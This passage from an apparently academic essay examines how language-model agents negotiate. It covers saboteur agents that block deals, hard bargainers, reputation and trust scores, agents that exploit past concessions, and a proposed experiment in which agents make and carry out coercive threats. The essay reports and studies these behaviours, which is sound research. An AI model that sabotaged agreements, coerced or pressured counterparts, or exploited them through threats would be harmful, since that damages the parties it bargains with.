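Many negotiations failed because one hard bargainer joined the saboteur in rejecting a deal that every honest party could have accepted. In the main version, this happened in about 90% of Gemini's failed negotiations with trust scores and up to 48% of Grok's. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognised in only 0.8% of cases that the saboteur's rejection made its own vote decisive. Some agents reasoned that their votes did not matter because the saboteur would reject the deal anyway.

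Instructions changed what Grok concluded from the same scores. With instructions, its hard bargainers more often reasoned that the saboteur would keep blocking, so they should settle with the parties they trusted. Proposers also more often designed deals to pass without the saboteur. Such deals made up at most 13% of the proposals examined when agents had no scores, and 41–52% when they had both scores and instructions.

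Trust scores could also hurt honest hard bargainers. Voters accepted fewer proposals from parties they distrusted, even when the offer exceeded their minimum. In most conditions, the distrusted proposer was usually the saboteur, but with Gemini's rubric scores, most of these votes were on proposals from honest hard bargainers. A reputation system that counts every refusal as obstruction may punish agents for resisting a bad deal.

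### Why sabotage is only indirect evidence

A saboteur and a coercer both block deals, but reputation affects them in opposite ways. TASMAN's saboteur preferred failure to any possible agreement, so no concession could get it to agree, and it did best when others didn't recognise it. A coercer wants an agreement on better terms, and benefits when others know that it carries out its threats.

The worst threat a party in TASMAN could make was to vote against a deal. Trust scores were private, so a party's record with one agent did not spread to the others. No party could leave for another group. The voting rule also let the honest parties bypass the saboteur, which is impossible in a negotiation between two parties.

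A coercer might not score poorly on the agents' own criteria for trust. The agents gave 73–77% of the weight to consistency and willingness to compromise, and Grok gave about half to consistency alone. A coercer that announces a demand and never changes it is consistent, though it would score badly on compromise. The experiment did not include such an agent, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

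The hard bargainers are somewhat better evidence, since they sought a deal but held out for a larger share. But the main results average the gains of all the honest parties, so they do not show whether hard bargainers got better terms because of a reputation for stubbornness.

### Bargaining without a reputation

Another experiment used the hold-up problem to test how language models behave when one side has little choice but to accept the other's terms. A seller can spend money adapting a product for one buyer before they agree on a price. The buyer can then offer almost nothing, and the seller is still better off accepting because nobody else wants the adapted product.

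In *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave this problem to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Adapting cost the seller $8,000 and raised the product's value to the buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. The table shows how often sellers invested under different contracts. The results for people come from an earlier laboratory experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz, who used the same numbers in euros instead of thousands of dollars. For example, adapting cost €8 and the contract price was €15.

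| Contract | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 0% |
| Fixed price of $15,000 | 23.4% | 0% |
| Buyer may buy at $15,000 or not at all | 90.9% | 100% |
| Buyer may buy at $15,000 or make a new offer | 67.2% | 0% |

Sellers refused to invest whenever the buyer could set the price afterwards. Their caution was justified, since none of the new buyer agents the researchers asked offered more than $1,000 for an adapted product. Removing the instruction to maximise profit hardly changed the sellers' decisions. Under the fixed price, buyers refused to sign because they expected to pay $15,000 for an unadapted product.

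These were single games between agents with no past or future, so they show how models use bargaining power but not how a reputation would restrain it. Suppose instead that the buyer meets a new seller each round, and every seller can see whether it paid earlier sellers a fair price p, in thousands of dollars. A fair buyer earns 22 − p per round. A buyer that pays almost nothing earns 22 once, after which sellers stop adapting and it earns 10 per round from the basic product. With a discount factor of γ, fairness pays if

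22 − p ≥ 22(1 − γ) + 10γ, or p ≤ 12γ.

The seller needs at least $8,000 to cover its cost, so reputation can protect the investment only if γ is at least 2/3. At γ = 0.9, reputation can support a price of up to $10,800, well below the $15,000 in the contracts. This protection works because sellers can see the buyer's record before they invest. Once a seller has paid for the adaptation, knowing that the buyer is ruthless makes the seller more likely to give in.

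### Repeated demands and pressure

Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, published a model in July in which excessive demands harm a seller's later business. The seller's profit each period is divided by a "relationship distance", which starts at 1. With a decay rate of 0.78 and a sensitivity of 1.5, both of which Xie uses in numerical examples, the distance next period, up to some maximum, is

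1 + 0.78 × (distance now − 1) + 1.5 × (amount by which the price exceeds the buyer's limit).

If the price is 0.4 above the limit, the distance rises from 1 to 1.6 and the next period's profit falls by 37.5%, other things equal. The loss shrinks over time but adds up to about two periods' profit before discounting. Even a rejected offer does this damage if the buyer can attribute it to the seller. When overcharging is profitable in the short run, a seller holds back only if it values later business enough and cannot reset its identity.

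This supports the case for lasting identities, but Xie assumes, rather than tests, that high demands reduce later trade. In the theory of toughness, the same demands can make later counterparts concede more. Xie's model also has no threats beyond the seller's price, and the buyer can always refuse to trade.

Experiments suggest that trained agents may become less willing to resist over time. In *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026), parties could veto each other's proposals, which could serve to punish demanding ones, or stand aside and let them pass. In one setting, after 100 disputes, vetoes made up 18.6% of the parties' planned responses for punishing the other side, compared with 38.8% in a control group. Apparent consensus was 83.6% in both. Agents may therefore seem to agree just as often while becoming less willing to punish excessive demands. The decline was small in the other settings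 highlighted and largely disappeared when the agents began training with more optimistic estimates, so it isn't a general rule.

In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), an agent bargains with the same suppliers for a simulated year, and each supplier has a fixed, hidden minimum price. A good agent remembers the lowest price a supplier has accepted and starts from there next time, so a supplier that concedes once faces demands for more. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested 17 models that negotiated on behalf of users. Very low offers reduced its "faithful success" rate by 7 percentage points, and stonewalling reduced it by 9. When an institution stonewalled, agents escalated the dispute 56% of the time. Models can therefore exploit past concessions and are sensitive to pressure, but these results do not show what happens when a reputation for applying pressure becomes public.

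### The experiment that would settle the matter

None of the studies examined here combines threats, public records and the freedom to leave. A direct test would put the same agents into a prisoner's dilemma and a coercive bargaining game with similar stakes, and vary public records and the freedom to leave separately in each.

In the bargaining game, a proposer could offer a division of 10 units and threaten to destroy 3 of the responder's units if the responder refused. The proposer would lose 1 unit by carrying out the threat. Without a deal, each side would get 4 units before any losses from the threat. A responder that doubts the threat should refuse anything below 4, while one that believes it might accept little more than 1.

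| | Prisoner's dilemma | Bargaining game |
|---|---|---|
| Fair outcome | 6 each | 5 each |
| Successful exploitation or coercion | 9 and 1 | about 9 and 1 |
| Mutual defection or no deal | 4 each | 4 each |
| Threat carried out | – | 3 and 1 |

A self-interested proposer would not carry out the threat in a single meeting, because doing so would reduce its payoff from 4 to 3. It could have a reason to carry it out only if later responders learned that it had. The game should have no known last round, and agents should take both roles equally often.

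Each game would have four versions. Agents would either see their partners' records or meet under new labels every round, and they would either have to play with an assigned partner or be able to leave before play began for a small penalty. In the bargaining game, the records would have to include offers, threats, refusals and punishments as well as completed deals.

Researchers would measure how often proposers make threats and carry them out, how far below 4 responders go, and how often responders refuse or leave. They could also count cases where pressure makes the other side demand more. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) already provides a measure of this, called conflict escalation, which records whether an agent responds to a push or a dismissal by raising its own demand.

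The most informative result would be the effect of records when nobody can leave. If records raise cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but lead to more threats and larger concessions in bargaining, the results from prisoner's dilemmas do not carry over. If records reduce coercion even when nobody can leave, agents must be resisting or punishing coercers for what they did to others. If records reduce coercion only when agents can leave, the supporters of partner choice are right about bargaining too, at least where victims have a better alternative.

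Some populations should include a few programs that always make and carry out threats. If every agent began by bargaining fairly, no agent would have a record of coercion for others to respond to, and researchers could mistake a lack of coercers for successful deterrence. With the programs included, researchers could see whether the other agents avoid known coercers, give in to them or start to imitate them. Language models and reinforcement learners should be tested in separate populations, since a language model may recognise blackmail from its training text while a reinforcement learner has to discover it.

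Comparing the effect of records in the two games requires four groups instead of two, so each group needs about twice as many runs for the same precision. A final version of the experiment should let proposers carry out threats against agents that have already left. If coercion returned, leaving would have worked only because it put victims out of reach.
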